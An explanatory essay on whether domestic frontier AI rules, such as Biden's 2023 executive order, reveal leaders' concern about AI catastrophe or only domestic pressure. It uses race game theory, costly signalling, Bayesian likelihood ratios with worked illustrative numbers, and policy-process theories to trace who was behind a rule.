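# Do domestic AI rules reveal what leaders believe, or only the pressure they are under?

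## What a domestic AI rule might show a rival government

A frontier AI rule is a law, order or formal commitment that places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. President Joe Biden signed one in October 2023, an executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the US federal government. The text of the order is compatible with two explanations that an analyst in Beijing might have given. One is that American leaders had come to fear that advanced AI may escape human control, and would accept a slower pace if China slowed as well. The other is that the president was responding to nervous voters and to open letters from well-known scientists, and would tell the laboratories to speed up as soon as China drew level.

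The choice between the briefs matters because there could be a race, in which states or their companies hurry to build more capable AI for fear that the other will get there first. A government in a race wants to know whether its rival would practise restraint by slowing down, limiting or sharing control of AI development when others might not. Leaders rarely tell a rival what they would do, and the rival has little reason to believe what they say. A domestic rule is public and usually binds somebody, so it is a natural place to look for evidence.

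In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) list Biden's order alongside the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at a British summit, and the government safety institutes that followed. They conclude that the perceived harm of losing control of AI has become "a concrete driver of state policy". However, they concede that they treat nations as single rational actors, when policy really comes out of "nested games" among people inside each nation, such as a ruling party's effort to keep the presidency. If the order came out of a contest for votes, it is evidence about that contest rather than about leaders' fear of losing control of AI.

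### Belief, motive and conduct

The analyst has three easily confused questions to answer: what the top decision-makers believe, why the government adopted the rule, and how the state would act in a race. Top decision-makers are the people who would decide the state's conduct in a race, such as a president or party leader, and they are often not the people who drafted or passed the rule. The relevant belief is concern, meaning the leader's own view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, held strongly enough to affect decisions.

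A leader's beliefs about AI may not match the rules adopted at home. A leader without concern may sign a rule under pressure, meaning any inducement that would influence a leader regardless of belief, such as votes, money, lobbying or a bargain within the party. Even a deeply concerned leader may adopt nothing, perhaps because the legislature refuses or because limits on one side alone look pointless.

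Concern about AI does not determine what a state does either. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a United States on the verge of building superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. Its leaders believe they have a 90% chance of controlling the system and a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which would end in loss of control or Chinese military dominance, and they consider these outcomes equally bad. Racing therefore carries half the risk of holding back, so leaders who care only about their state's survival would race. These leaders are not complacent about AI, and they would hold back if they put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, even if they thought the technology was just as dangerous.

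### How concern can change the game

A rival should care what these leaders believe because game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each side prefers joint restraint as long as it trusts the other to hold back too.

The model that Roussel and colleagues built shows how concern can turn the one into the other. Two states each choose to pause or to race. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both sides *C*. A winner that paused never causes a catastrophe, while a winner that raced causes one 15% of the time, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. A state's expected payoff is

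P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is its own safety level and *r* the rival's, each equal to 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing. Racing against a rival that pauses also improves the odds of winning. For two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology, it lifts them from 50% to about 82%.

In a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) where both leaderships think a catastrophe is exactly as bad as a win is good (*C* = 1), the formula gives a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell shows State A's payoff, then State B's.

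| *C* = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **A races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

State A does better by racing than by pausing, whether B pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 0.28, when each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. If both leaderships instead judge a catastrophe to be three times as bad as a win is good, and nothing else changes, the game becomes a stag hunt.

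| *C* = 3 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| **A races** | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

Racing while the rival pauses now brings 0.33, less than the 0.50 from joint restraint, so neither side has a reason to cheat on a partner it trusts to pause. A state without that trust still races, because pausing alone is its worst result. With these settings, the incentive to cheat disappears once *C* passes about 1.6, but a state would pause even if it expected its rival to race only above roughly 8.9. A smaller prize lowers the first threshold, to about 0.8 if the loser kept 30% of the winner's gains. A willingness to pause can therefore reflect modest hopes for the technology as well as fear of it.

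A's best choice depends on what it thinks B believes. If A holds the higher estimate and B the lower one, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too. If A holds the higher estimate but is unsure about B, it should pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above about 48%. If A's *C* is 5, that threshold drops to about 20%. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the worse a race looks compared with joint restraint, the less certain a state needs to be that the other side will hold back.

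Other models give this argument less support. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a larger shared catastrophe fails to deter racing and instead widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which rational players deploy early even though they expect a loss, because a near winner-takes-all prize leaves little value in waiting. The region disappears when the players face private liability equal to twice the shared damage, which suggests that who is liable for a disaster matters more in this model than how large it is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states value capability relative to a rival's, and that defeat by the rival is an immediate danger while misaligned AI is a prospective one. A leader could therefore be sincerely concerned about misaligned AI and still discount the danger.

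The risk of disaster can create a prisoner's dilemma where none existed. In the repeated game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely earn 59 each, and two who never do earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk passes about 13%, both players do better if they both develop safely, but each is still tempted to develop unsafely in every round.

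These models differ in what leaders expect their own restraint to achieve. Leaders who are concerned about a disaster have reason to pause if they believe pausing makes it less likely, but they may hurry if they expect another country to cause it anyway. Good evidence of concern therefore helps an analyst judge which game a rival government may be playing, but the analyst still has to work out what that government expects others to do.

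### Signal and index

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis sorted such evidence into signals and indices. A signal is an act or statement meant to change what another party believes. An index is behaviour that is evidence because it is hard to fake or because nobody staged it for the observer. Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, summarises the distinction as one between signals that an actor can send "on the cheap" and indices, which are too costly or too integral to the actor's make-up to fake. Snyder adds that scholars now commonly speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead. The two pairs differ slightly, since even a costly signal has an intended audience and an index need not have one.

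A leader's speech at an international summit is a signal, while a statute that binds a country's own companies, passed after months of argument in which no one considered foreigners, is closer to an index. The difference matters in reassurance, the attempt to convince a rival that one's aims are compatible with its own. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a signal is credible only if sending it would harm a hypothetical dishonest sender, one whose aims conflict with the receiver's. Such a sender has a strong incentive to imitate a friendly one. It could sign a declaration with little sacrifice, but it would be more reluctant to hamper its own laboratories for years.

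An index is evidence about whoever produced it. The legislators, officials, companies and campaigners who fought over the statute revealed something about themselves, but the president who signed it may have revealed only a preference for avoiding a fight. Yoder argues that weak states often cooperate because stronger ones constrain them, so their cooperation is a poor guide to what they will do once the constraint lifts. Much the same is true of a leader under heavy domestic pressure.

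A rule's purpose can also be unclear. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage imagines a government that requires companies to test whether a language model could help someone build a biological weapon, and to document the model's known biases. Only the weapons test concerns catastrophic risk, and a rule with both requirements may have passed because of people who cared about bias. Yoder considers this kind of ambiguity one of the main barriers to reassurance, because a receiver cannot tell which issue motivated the sender.

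Brundage also points to a benefit of domestic rules that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. The rules produce evidence about the AI systems themselves, such as test results and records of precautions, and a rival that can see this evidence has less reason to cut corners to keep up. A president who signs such a rule without being concerned about AI might still make restraint a little easier for the other side.

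### Four ways to pay for a signal

In 1997, James Fearon described two kinds of cost that can make a signal believable, sunk costs and tied hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguished four, based on when the sender bears the cost and whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. The examples below come from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), in which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these four to AI.

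| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms |
| Installment costs | Later, often in stages | No | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres |
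| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender recovers some of the cost by following through | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

Licensing and registration are only partly sunk costs, although CSET lists them as such on the ground that the government accounts for their cost from the start. Quek observes that most real signals are mixtures, such as a nuclear base abroad, where the money spent on building it is a sunk cost and the money needed each year to run it is an installment cost. Setting up a licensing office and writing the forms is likewise a sunk cost, but most of the burden lies in years of applications, inspections and delay, which a later government can cancel. Brundage noted before the 2024 election that Donald Trump had indicated he would reverse Biden's order if elected, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. A foreign analyst who in 2023 had included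 a decade of compliance in the order's cost would have badly overestimated it.

Tied hands work through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. Yoder doubts that audience costs help much with reassuring an adversary. Hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for dropping a concession to an adversary, and experiments have found that audience costs are weaker for broken assurances than for broken threats, or absent. Yoder also cites Fearon's observation that long-term commitments are less closely associated with the leader who made them. A president who promised limits on AI and abandoned them because China was catching up might well lose no political support at home.

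Quek tested all four mechanisms in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another over a piece of territory, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged whether the first country would carry out the threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. These results concern threats of war and may not apply to restraint. A country that buys weapons can use them if it fights, whereas Yoder argues that restraint tends to leave even an honest sender more exposed. Research on interpretable models may be an exception, because it benefits a state that intends to be careful. But it may also benefit a state that intends to race, since engineers can more easily improve a system they understand, and in that case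 a rival would learn rather little from it.

### Who bears the cost

Theories of costly signalling usually assume that the sender of a signal also bears the burden it creates. The burden of a frontier AI rule may fall on the leader, the state or the companies, and the analyst needs to know which.

For companies, complying with a rule means staff time, delay and disclosure. CSET warns that private firms may have interests at odds with those of the countries where they are based, and may see costs differently from governments, so a heavy burden on a developer is not necessarily a sacrifice by the president. It may not be a sacrifice by the developer either. Brundage notes that when the law requires every company to share certain information, none has to take the commercial risk of sharing it alone. In a one-page summary of the same study, CSET suggests that matching words and actions from government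 and industry can be a powerful source of costly signalling. This is true, but the two may also agree because the rule suits the companies.

A rule that slows a state's laboratories relative to a rival's deserves more weight than one that asks for paperwork, because falling behind is what a leader bent on winning a race would most want to avoid. If the leadership cared only about staying ahead, a requirement to pause training above some level of capability would be hard to explain, much harder than a requirement to hand over test results.

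A domestic rule can lose a leader votes and donations and leave them owing favours within their party, but it can also win them support. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 in which 61% of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity, and report that about 60% supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Biden signed the order five months after that poll. It imposed a reporting duty on developers, gave up little of the country's capability, and moved in a direction that most voters seemed to favour. A president with no fear of catastrophe could have signed it just to please voters, and the analyst in Beijing would need to estimate how likely that was before treating the order as evidence of fear.

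## How far a rule adopted under pressure should shift a rival's estimate

To infer a leader's beliefs from a signature, an analyst has to estimate how likely a concerned leader would have been to sign the rule in those circumstances, and how likely an unconcerned one would have been. The analyst learns very little if both would almost certainly have signed, but a good deal if a concerned leader was much more likely to sign.

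The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one explanation is true than if the other is. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, turns it into a new estimate:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. Multiplying the odds by a ratio above 1 raises them, by a ratio below 1 lowers them, and by a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

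A high likelihood ratio does not by itself make a claim probable. In the encyclopedia entry's example, Americans who died in 2000 were about ten times as likely as survivors to be 75 or older, yet only about 8% of people that age died, because fewer than 1% of all Americans did. Similarly, a rule can be strong evidence that a leader is concerned, but an analyst who began with serious doubts may still think the leader probably isn't.

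The CIA once tested the rule in this form, in a trial that Jack Zlotnick describes in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence, and a computer stored the odds and did the multiplication. When an analyst thought troops were twice as likely to move to a border if war was coming than if it wasn't, the computer doubled the odds of war. The analysts had to suppose each hypothesis true in turn and ask how likely the evidence would then be. Zlotnick thought this freed them from having to defend positions they had already taken.

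### One signature in different circumstances

The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often concerned leaders sign frontier AI rules. Suppose the analyst starts with a 30% chance that the leader is concerned. The odds are then 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43.

Suppose nobody is pushing the leader in either direction. A concerned leader signs with probability 0.60, since some would doubt that the rule would work or object to limits on their own side alone. An unconcerned leader signs with probability 0.10, perhaps on an adviser's recommendation. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds rise to about 2.57 and the estimate becomes 2.57/(1 + 2.57), or about 72%.

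If voters, donors and the leader's own party all want the rule, a concerned leader might sign with probability 0.95 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.80. The ratio then drops to about 1.19, and the rival's estimate rises only to about 34%, even though the rule and the signature are the same as before.

If the same groups are strongly against the rule, a concerned leader might sign with probability 0.30 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.02. The ratio is 15, and the estimate rises to about 87%. If everyone is demanding the rule, a concerned leader might refuse to sign with probability 0.05 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.20. The ratio for a refusal is 0.25, and the estimate falls to about 10%.

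| What the leader does | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | Likelihood ratio | Estimate of concern, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, with no pressure | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 72% |
| Signs under strong pressure to sign | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 34% |
| Signs despite strong pressure not to | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 87% |
| Refuses despite strong pressure to sign | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 10% |

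Pressure to sign makes a signature weaker evidence of concern, but not evidence against it. Even if the pressure were so strong that every leader signed, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 30%. Concerned presidents give in to voters too, so an analyst who hears that a president gave in would be going too far to conclude that the president does not care about AI. The signature could count against concern only if a concerned leader were less likely to sign than an unconcerned one.

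When a leader is under strong pressure to sign a rule, the analyst should expect a signature about 85% of the time. A signature therefore moves the estimate by only four points, while a refusal, which is much less likely, moves it by twenty.

Acts that go against pressure are the most informative, and psychologists have long made the same point about how people judge each other. Rosenfield and Stephan (1977), in *When discounting fails*, describe Harold Kelley's "augmenting principle", which holds that the more causes should have prevented an act, the more an observer attributes it to whatever other causes remain. *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior* cites a 1961 finding by Jones, Davis and Gergen that people learn more about someone who steps out of a role than about someone who plays it as expected.

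However, the estimate of 87% depends heavily on the 2% chance that an unconcerned leader signs against pressure, which is the number the analyst is least likely to know. If the chance is 5%, the ratio falls from 15 to 6 and the estimate to 72%. If it is 1%, the estimate rises to 93%. The analyst may also be wrong that the leader signed against pressure. A president who seems to defy the technology companies may be doing a favour for a donor whom nobody has noticed.

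A refusal may also reveal little about what a leader believes. The 10% figure assumes that a concerned leader would hardly ever refuse a popular AI rule. But such a leader might refuse a bill they think is badly drafted or would block a better one. If a concerned leader has a 0.15 probability of refusing this bill, the ratio is 0.75 and the estimate falls only to about 24%.

When leaders face strong pressure not to sign, a leader's failure to sign is weak evidence of complacency. With the numbers above, 70% of concerned leaders and 98% of unconcerned ones would not sign, so the rival's estimate that a leader is concerned falls only from 30% to about 23%. Yoder sees this as a general weakness of reassurance: if a cooperative act requires a large sacrifice even from an honest state, honest states will often not perform it, and rivals then can't distinguish them from other states.

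### How much weight the numbers can bear

Analysts who start with different estimates of what a leader believes should still differ after the leader signs a rule. If the leader signs without pressure, an analyst who starts at 10% will move to 40%, and one who starts at 60% will move to 90%. If the leader signs under strong pressure, the same analysts will move only to 12% and 64%, no closer to agreement than before.

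The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people with different starting estimates can still agree on the likelihoods if they have objective information, such as how often an effect follows a cause. A doctor, for example, can look up how often a test misses a disease. No one has a comparable record for leaders and AI rules, so two analysts may well disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as their starting estimates. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* reports that when CIA analysts applied the method to the Middle East, the results were less satisfying than in their two simpler studies.

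Zlotnick reports the standard reply to this complaint, that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much but hide it. That seems right for AI rules. Two officials could argue for a long time about whether an order "shows real concern" without finding out why they disagree. If one thinks an unconcerned president would have signed it with probability 0.10 and the other says 0.80, they can look at what the president stood to gain.

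### When the analyst cannot see the pressure

An observer abroad will often be unsure whether a leader faced strong pressure to sign or none. If the observer thinks both are equally likely, the chance that a concerned leader would sign is the average of 0.60 and 0.95, or 0.775, and the chance that an unconcerned leader would sign is the average of 0.10 and 0.80, or 0.45. The ratio of the two chances is about 1.72, which raises the observer's estimate that the leader is concerned to about 42%.

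This estimate is well below 53%, the midpoint between 72% and 34%, because the signature is also evidence of pressure. Leaders of both kinds sign much more often under pressure, so an analyst who initially put the probability of pressure at 50% should now put it at about 77%.

Uncertainty about pressure also limits what an analyst can learn by counting rules. Suppose the leader signs a second rule, and the pressure was either there both times or absent both times. The estimate should then be about 45%. Multiplying by 1.72 again would give about 56%, which is too high because a second signature also makes it more likely that the leader was under pressure. Zlotnick calls this problem "nonindependence", meaning that the value of one item of evidence depends on the items that came before it. Treating Biden's order, the Bletchley Declaration and the new safety institutes as three separate proofs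 of concern risks the same mistake, because one wave of public worry may have produced all three.

If the analyst learns about the pressure only later, from a memoir or from lobbying records, the earlier estimate should come down. An analyst who had assumed there was no pressure and moved from 30% to 72% should drop to 34% on learning that voters, donors and the party had all demanded the rule. This follows Kelley's discounting principle, which Gilbert and Malone (1995) describe in *The Correspondence Bias* as a warning not to attribute an effect to one cause when another plausible cause is present. Their examples include a senator who speaks in favour of abortion rights to a liberal audience, and who may believe what he says or may simply want to please them. The principle describes how observers should reason, but they often don't follow it.

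How far the estimate should fall depends on the possible causes of the rule. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) gives the example of someone who sees their wet lawn and thinks the new sprinklers must have worked, then reads that it rained overnight and becomes less confident. The paper reports that the proper amount of discounting depends on how common each cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many there are.

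How far an AI rule should shift the estimate depends heavily on how reliably pressure would make an unconcerned leader sign it. The estimate of 34% was based on pressure strong enough to make such a leader sign four times out of five. If the polls were only mildly favourable, an unconcerned leader might sign with probability 0.40 and a concerned one with probability 0.80. The ratio would then be 2 and the estimate 46%. The analyst therefore has to judge how many unconcerned leaders would have given in to the pressure, as well as whether it existed.

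Without that judgement, an analyst can explain away almost anything. In Zlotnick's example, a large country threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops towards the border. By then, an analyst who doubts that there will be an invasion has usually narrowed that doubt to the view that the large country will do everything short of invading. The troop movements fit this view nearly as well as they fit an invasion, so the ratio is close to 1 and the analyst learns almost nothing. An official in Beijing who is convinced that American leaders do not fear AI could dismiss every new American rule in the same way, since there is always a poll or a lobby to point to. An analyst can test the pressure explanation by looking for leaders who faced similar pressure and refused. If there are many, pressure is a weaker explanation than it seemed.

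The leader may also be trying to impress the foreign observer. If a president knows that Beijing reads American rules as evidence of restraint, even an unconcerned president gains something by signing one. Suppose that, without any domestic pressure, this motive raises an unconcerned leader's chance of signing from 0.10 to 0.40. The ratio then falls from 6 to 1.5, and the rival's estimate falls from 72% to 39%. A rule that a leader adopted without considering foreign observers avoids this problem, which is the advantage of an index over a signal.

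A leader who is concerned about AI has trouble proving it by adopting a rule under pressure. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, argue that rewards and punishments create doubt about why people do good deeds, and that this doubt can make people less willing to do them. A president who signs an AI rule when 60% of voters want it gives rivals little evidence of sincerity. To give more, the president would have to sign before the rule became popular or go further than voters were asking.

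A rule is evidence of what a leader believed when signing it, and it becomes weaker evidence of their current beliefs as time passes. Before the discovery of the missiles in Cuba in 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to the island was purely defensive. Zlotnick remarks that even an analyst who trusted these assurances should not have treated them as permanent, since governments change their minds. Likewise, a leader who signed a rule a year ago may have changed their mind after new models and new advice, so the analyst should move some of the way back towards the original 30%.

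### When pressure and belief are linked

The calculation so far has assumed that concerned and unconcerned leaders are equally likely to face pressure. This will often be wrong, because voters choose their leaders. Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, point out that elections allow the public to screen officials but may also induce officials to pander. Pandering makes a signature under pressure weak evidence of what a leader believes. Screening makes it stronger evidence, because an electorate that worries about AI is more likely to have picked a leader who worries too.

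Suppose that 70% of concerned leaders face strong public pressure for AI rules, but only 35% of unconcerned ones do. The pressure is then itself evidence of concern, with a likelihood ratio of 2. Combined with the signature's ratio of 1.19, it raises the estimate from 30% to about 50%, compared with 34% when pressure and belief were unrelated. The signature adds as little as it did before, and nearly all of the difference comes from what the analyst has learned about the electorate. If the original 30% already took account of the voters' mood, adding this evidence would count it twice.

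Pressure and concern can also be negatively linked. Campaigners with limited money may concentrate on leaders who seem indifferent rather than those who would act anyway. If 35% of concerned leaders and 70% of unconcerned ones face strong pressure, the pressure has a ratio of 0.5, and the estimate after the signature is about 20%, below the starting point of 30%. Khemlani and Oppenheimer reserve the word "discounting" for a fall below the original estimate, and call a fall back to it "explaining away". With AI rules, a fall below the original estimate is justified only if the analyst has some reason to think that concerned leaders tend to face less pressure.

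*The Politician and the Judge* also separates the wish to stay in office from the wish to leave a legacy. A president who cannot run again has less need to please voters, so a rule signed late in a final term is closer to one adopted without pressure. But a legacy does not always reflect conviction. The paper allows for an official whose achievements are favours to an interest group that later returns them.

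Leaders can create the pressure they later respond to. If a prime minister spends a year warning the public about AI and then signs a rule because the public demands it, an analyst who counts that demand as an outside cause will underestimate the prime minister's concern. A leader who started warning people before the polls moved was not following public opinion. But an unconcerned politician may start a scare because it is useful, for instance to embarrass an opponent who is close to the technology companies. Early warnings are better evidence of concern if they brought the politician no obvious gain.

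A single incident can make both the public and the leader more concerned about AI. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident, and the analyst thinks the accident alone raises the chance that the leader is concerned from 30% to 50%. Voters demand a rule and the leader signs it. With the ratio of 1.19 for a signature under pressure, the estimate rises from 50% to about 54%. Most of the increase comes from the accident, so a rival government that had heard of it could have reached nearly the same estimate without reading the rule. An analyst who compared leaders who signed such rules with those who did not would find the signers more concerned, and might wrongly treat the rule as the main evidence of that concern.

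Letters and warnings addressed to a leader are also hard to weigh as evidence, because the senders may want to change what the leader believes. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. Kennedy hoped to prevent the shipments, so the warnings might have made them less likely. An analyst working mechanically would instead raise the odds that missiles were on their way, because Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if they were. Zlotnick advises judging such evidence directly, by asking what the odds would be after it if they had been even before. The answer serves as the likelihood ratio.

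An analyst can treat an open letter from scientists to a president in the same way. If the analyst thinks the letter would turn even odds that the president is concerned about AI into odds of 3 to 2, the ratio is 1.5, and an estimate of 30% rises to 39%. The letter then counts as evidence of concern as well as a source of pressure. The analyst still has to separate the two effects, because a letter can make a president worry about AI or only about the next election.

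### What the leader put into the rule

A leader under pressure to adopt some rule can still have a choice about what it contains. A president who has to sign something may be able to decide whether laboratories must stop training a dangerous model or only report on it, when the duties begin, which companies are exempt, and whether enforcement is funded. A rival can learn about the president's beliefs from these choices even when the signature reveals nothing about them.

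In the earlier example, a leader's signature under strong pressure raised the rival's estimate that the leader is concerned from 30% to 34%. If concerned leaders who sign choose a strong version of the rule with probability 0.60, and unconcerned ones with probability 0.15, a strong version has a ratio of 4. Multiplying this by the 1.19 for the signature raises the estimate to about 67%. A weak version has a ratio of 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47, which lowers the estimate to about 19% after the signature is included. So a leader who weakens a popular rule before signing it may give a rival more reason to doubt their concern than if there had been no rule to sign.

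This works only if the leader controlled the rule's content. If companies could block nearly any strong version, a concerned leader might secure one with probability 0.20 and an unconcerned leader with probability 0.02. A weak rule would then leave the estimate at about 29%, because most concerned leaders would also have had to accept one. A strong rule would raise it to about 84%. If instead the legislature wrote a strong bill and the leader could only accept or reject it, the bill's strength is evidence about the legislators. The analyst can then use only the fact that the leader signed, which puts the estimate at 34%.

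A rule's strength is also hard to judge from outside. A concerned leader may prefer a modest rule that will last to an ambitious one that a court or a successor will throw out. Detail can mislead too, since a long and technically precise order may reflect only the skill of the staff who drafted it. A leader's personal intervention, such as insisting on a clause that allies wanted to drop, is better evidence of what the leader believes.

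What a law's clauses cover matters as much as how strict they are. Yoder notes that a state with hostile aims has reason to present its cooperative acts as responses to whatever the other side cares about most. A government that passed an AI law to calm voters about jobs or children's use of chatbots could describe it abroad as a law against catastrophe, though it would find the clauses harder to misrepresent than the motive. If the law's tests and penalties all concern chatbots for children, even the strictest version is little evidence that anyone in the government fears losing control of AI. A strict test for dangerous capabilities that no voter had asked for would be better evidence, provided the leader was the one who wanted it.

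## How to find out who was behind a rule

To estimate how readily an unconcerned leader would have adopted a rule, an analyst needs to know who wanted it, who wrote it and who could have stopped it. These are often different people. In California and New York, for instance, state legislators introduced the frontier AI bills and governors decided whether to sign them, but none of these people would decide how the United States acts in a race.

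### Five explanations and their traces

Some rules are the work of an advocacy coalition, a lasting alliance of officials, experts, companies and campaigners who share beliefs about a policy and work together for it. The political scientist Paul Sabatier proposed the idea in 1988 and developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. Sabatier and Weible, in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, describe it as a way to deal with "wicked" problems, which involve conflicting goals, technical disputes and several levels of government. That fits AI regulation well. The textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions* gives Sabatier's definition, under which members must coordinate their activity over time as well as agree. The framework assumes that people engage in politics to act on their beliefs and not simply on their material interests, according to a handbook chapter on Sabatier's work, *Paul A. Sabatier, “An Advocacy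 Coalition Framework of Policy Change...”*

Coalition members tend to compromise on details but not on their core beliefs, and Sabatier thought observers needed a decade or more to judge a coalition's effect on policy. If a coalition was behind a rule, its members and their proposals should appear in reports, advisory committees and failed bills from years earlier. People who met for the first time to support one bill may want different things from it.

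Other rules serve an organised interest, such as an industry or a trade union. In the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulatory capture, agencies protect an industry in return for political support. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) describes how later theorists put more weight on information. Companies know more than officials about their own products, and an agency that wants this knowledge may have to bring its aims closer to the industry's. An agency with little expertise of its own can end up leaving much of the rule-making to the companies it regulates, even if they have paid no one.

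Companies sometimes want rules because the rules hurt their competitors. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers gained because legal shops had to close. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument, and politicians could please both groups. Similarly, a safety campaigner and a large AI developer might back the same testing requirement, the campaigner for fear of a catastrophe and the developer because smaller competitors could not afford the tests.

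Governments can have commercial motives too. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that companies can win lax rules from a country by bringing it jobs and exports, as technology firms did in Ireland. They argue that regulatory capture can also produce national rules that hinder imports and favour local firms. They draw on historical cases such as cloud computing and data protection, and do not measure how often this happens with AI. Still, a government that sees a rival impose strict licensing on foreign models should consider protectionism before it concludes that the rival is acting out of fear.

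Leaders also adopt rules because they expect to lose votes if they don't. If so, public worry should rise before politicians act, and the rule should address that worry. A heavily publicized announcement just before an election fits this explanation, although a leader with real convictions would also want the credit. Voter pressure is a poor explanation for detailed duties on a subject few voters have heard of, such as how developers protect the files containing a trained model.

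A legislative entrepreneur is a legislator who puts time and reputation into advancing a proposal that would otherwise stall. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that problems, proposals and political circumstances develop largely separately, and that a "policy window" opens briefly when they come together, often after an accident or an election. The entrepreneur has a proposal ready and presents it as a solution to the current problem. A poor fit between the two can be a clue that the proposal came first, since a bill written before an accident may do little to prevent similar accidents.

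The leader may also believe that the rule is needed. If so, the leader should have shown some sign of that belief before the rule became popular, should defend the clauses that deal with catastrophe, and should behave consistently with the belief in private.

| Explanation | Trace to expect | Trace that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy coalition | The same people press the same proposals for years, inside and outside government | The supporters had no contact before the bill and parted after it |
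| Organised interests | Clauses match an organisation's requests and help it against competitors | The organisation lost on the clauses it cared about most |
| Public opinion | Polls moved before politicians did, and the rule covers what voters feared | The leader moved first, or the main duties concern something few voters knew about |
| Legislative entrepreneur | One legislator's text was ready before the event that gave it a chance | The bill advanced just as fast after its sponsor had left |
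| Leader's conviction | The leader acted early, acted in private too, and protected strict clauses at some cost | The leader weakened the rule when free to keep it strong |

Several of these explanations will usually be true of the same rule. A bill may exist because of a policy entrepreneur, move forward in a particular year because of an accident, and win a majority because of the polls. The leader's conviction can explain only what the leader chose to do, such as signing the bill or insisting on a clause.

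Lobbying, like an open letter, can change what a leader believes. An analyst who learns from records that a laboratory's staff visited the president still has to find out whether they brought evidence of danger or promises of support.

### Tracing a rule step by step

An invented case shows how an analyst might trace who was behind a rule. In March, a senator files a bill that would require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and nothing happens. In May of the following year, an AI system disables a hospital network, and by June 70% of voters want new rules. In July, a large developer writes to the government supporting the bill but proposes that it cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The president endorses the bill in August and signs it in November, with the developer's threshold included.

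The analyst can start by dating each actor's first action. The senator filed the bill 14 months before the accident, so the accident cannot have prompted it. The senator looks like Kingdon's policy entrepreneur, who already has a proposal ready. The president spoke up after the accident, the poll and the letter, so these dates cannot show which of the three mattered. Earlier records might help, because if the president had been asking security officials about AI risks two years before, the belief came before the pressure.

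Dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can prove one. Much of the persuasion happens in private, usually before anyone acts publicly. Politicians also act on what they expect, so a president who speaks up before the polls change may have anticipated the voters' reaction.

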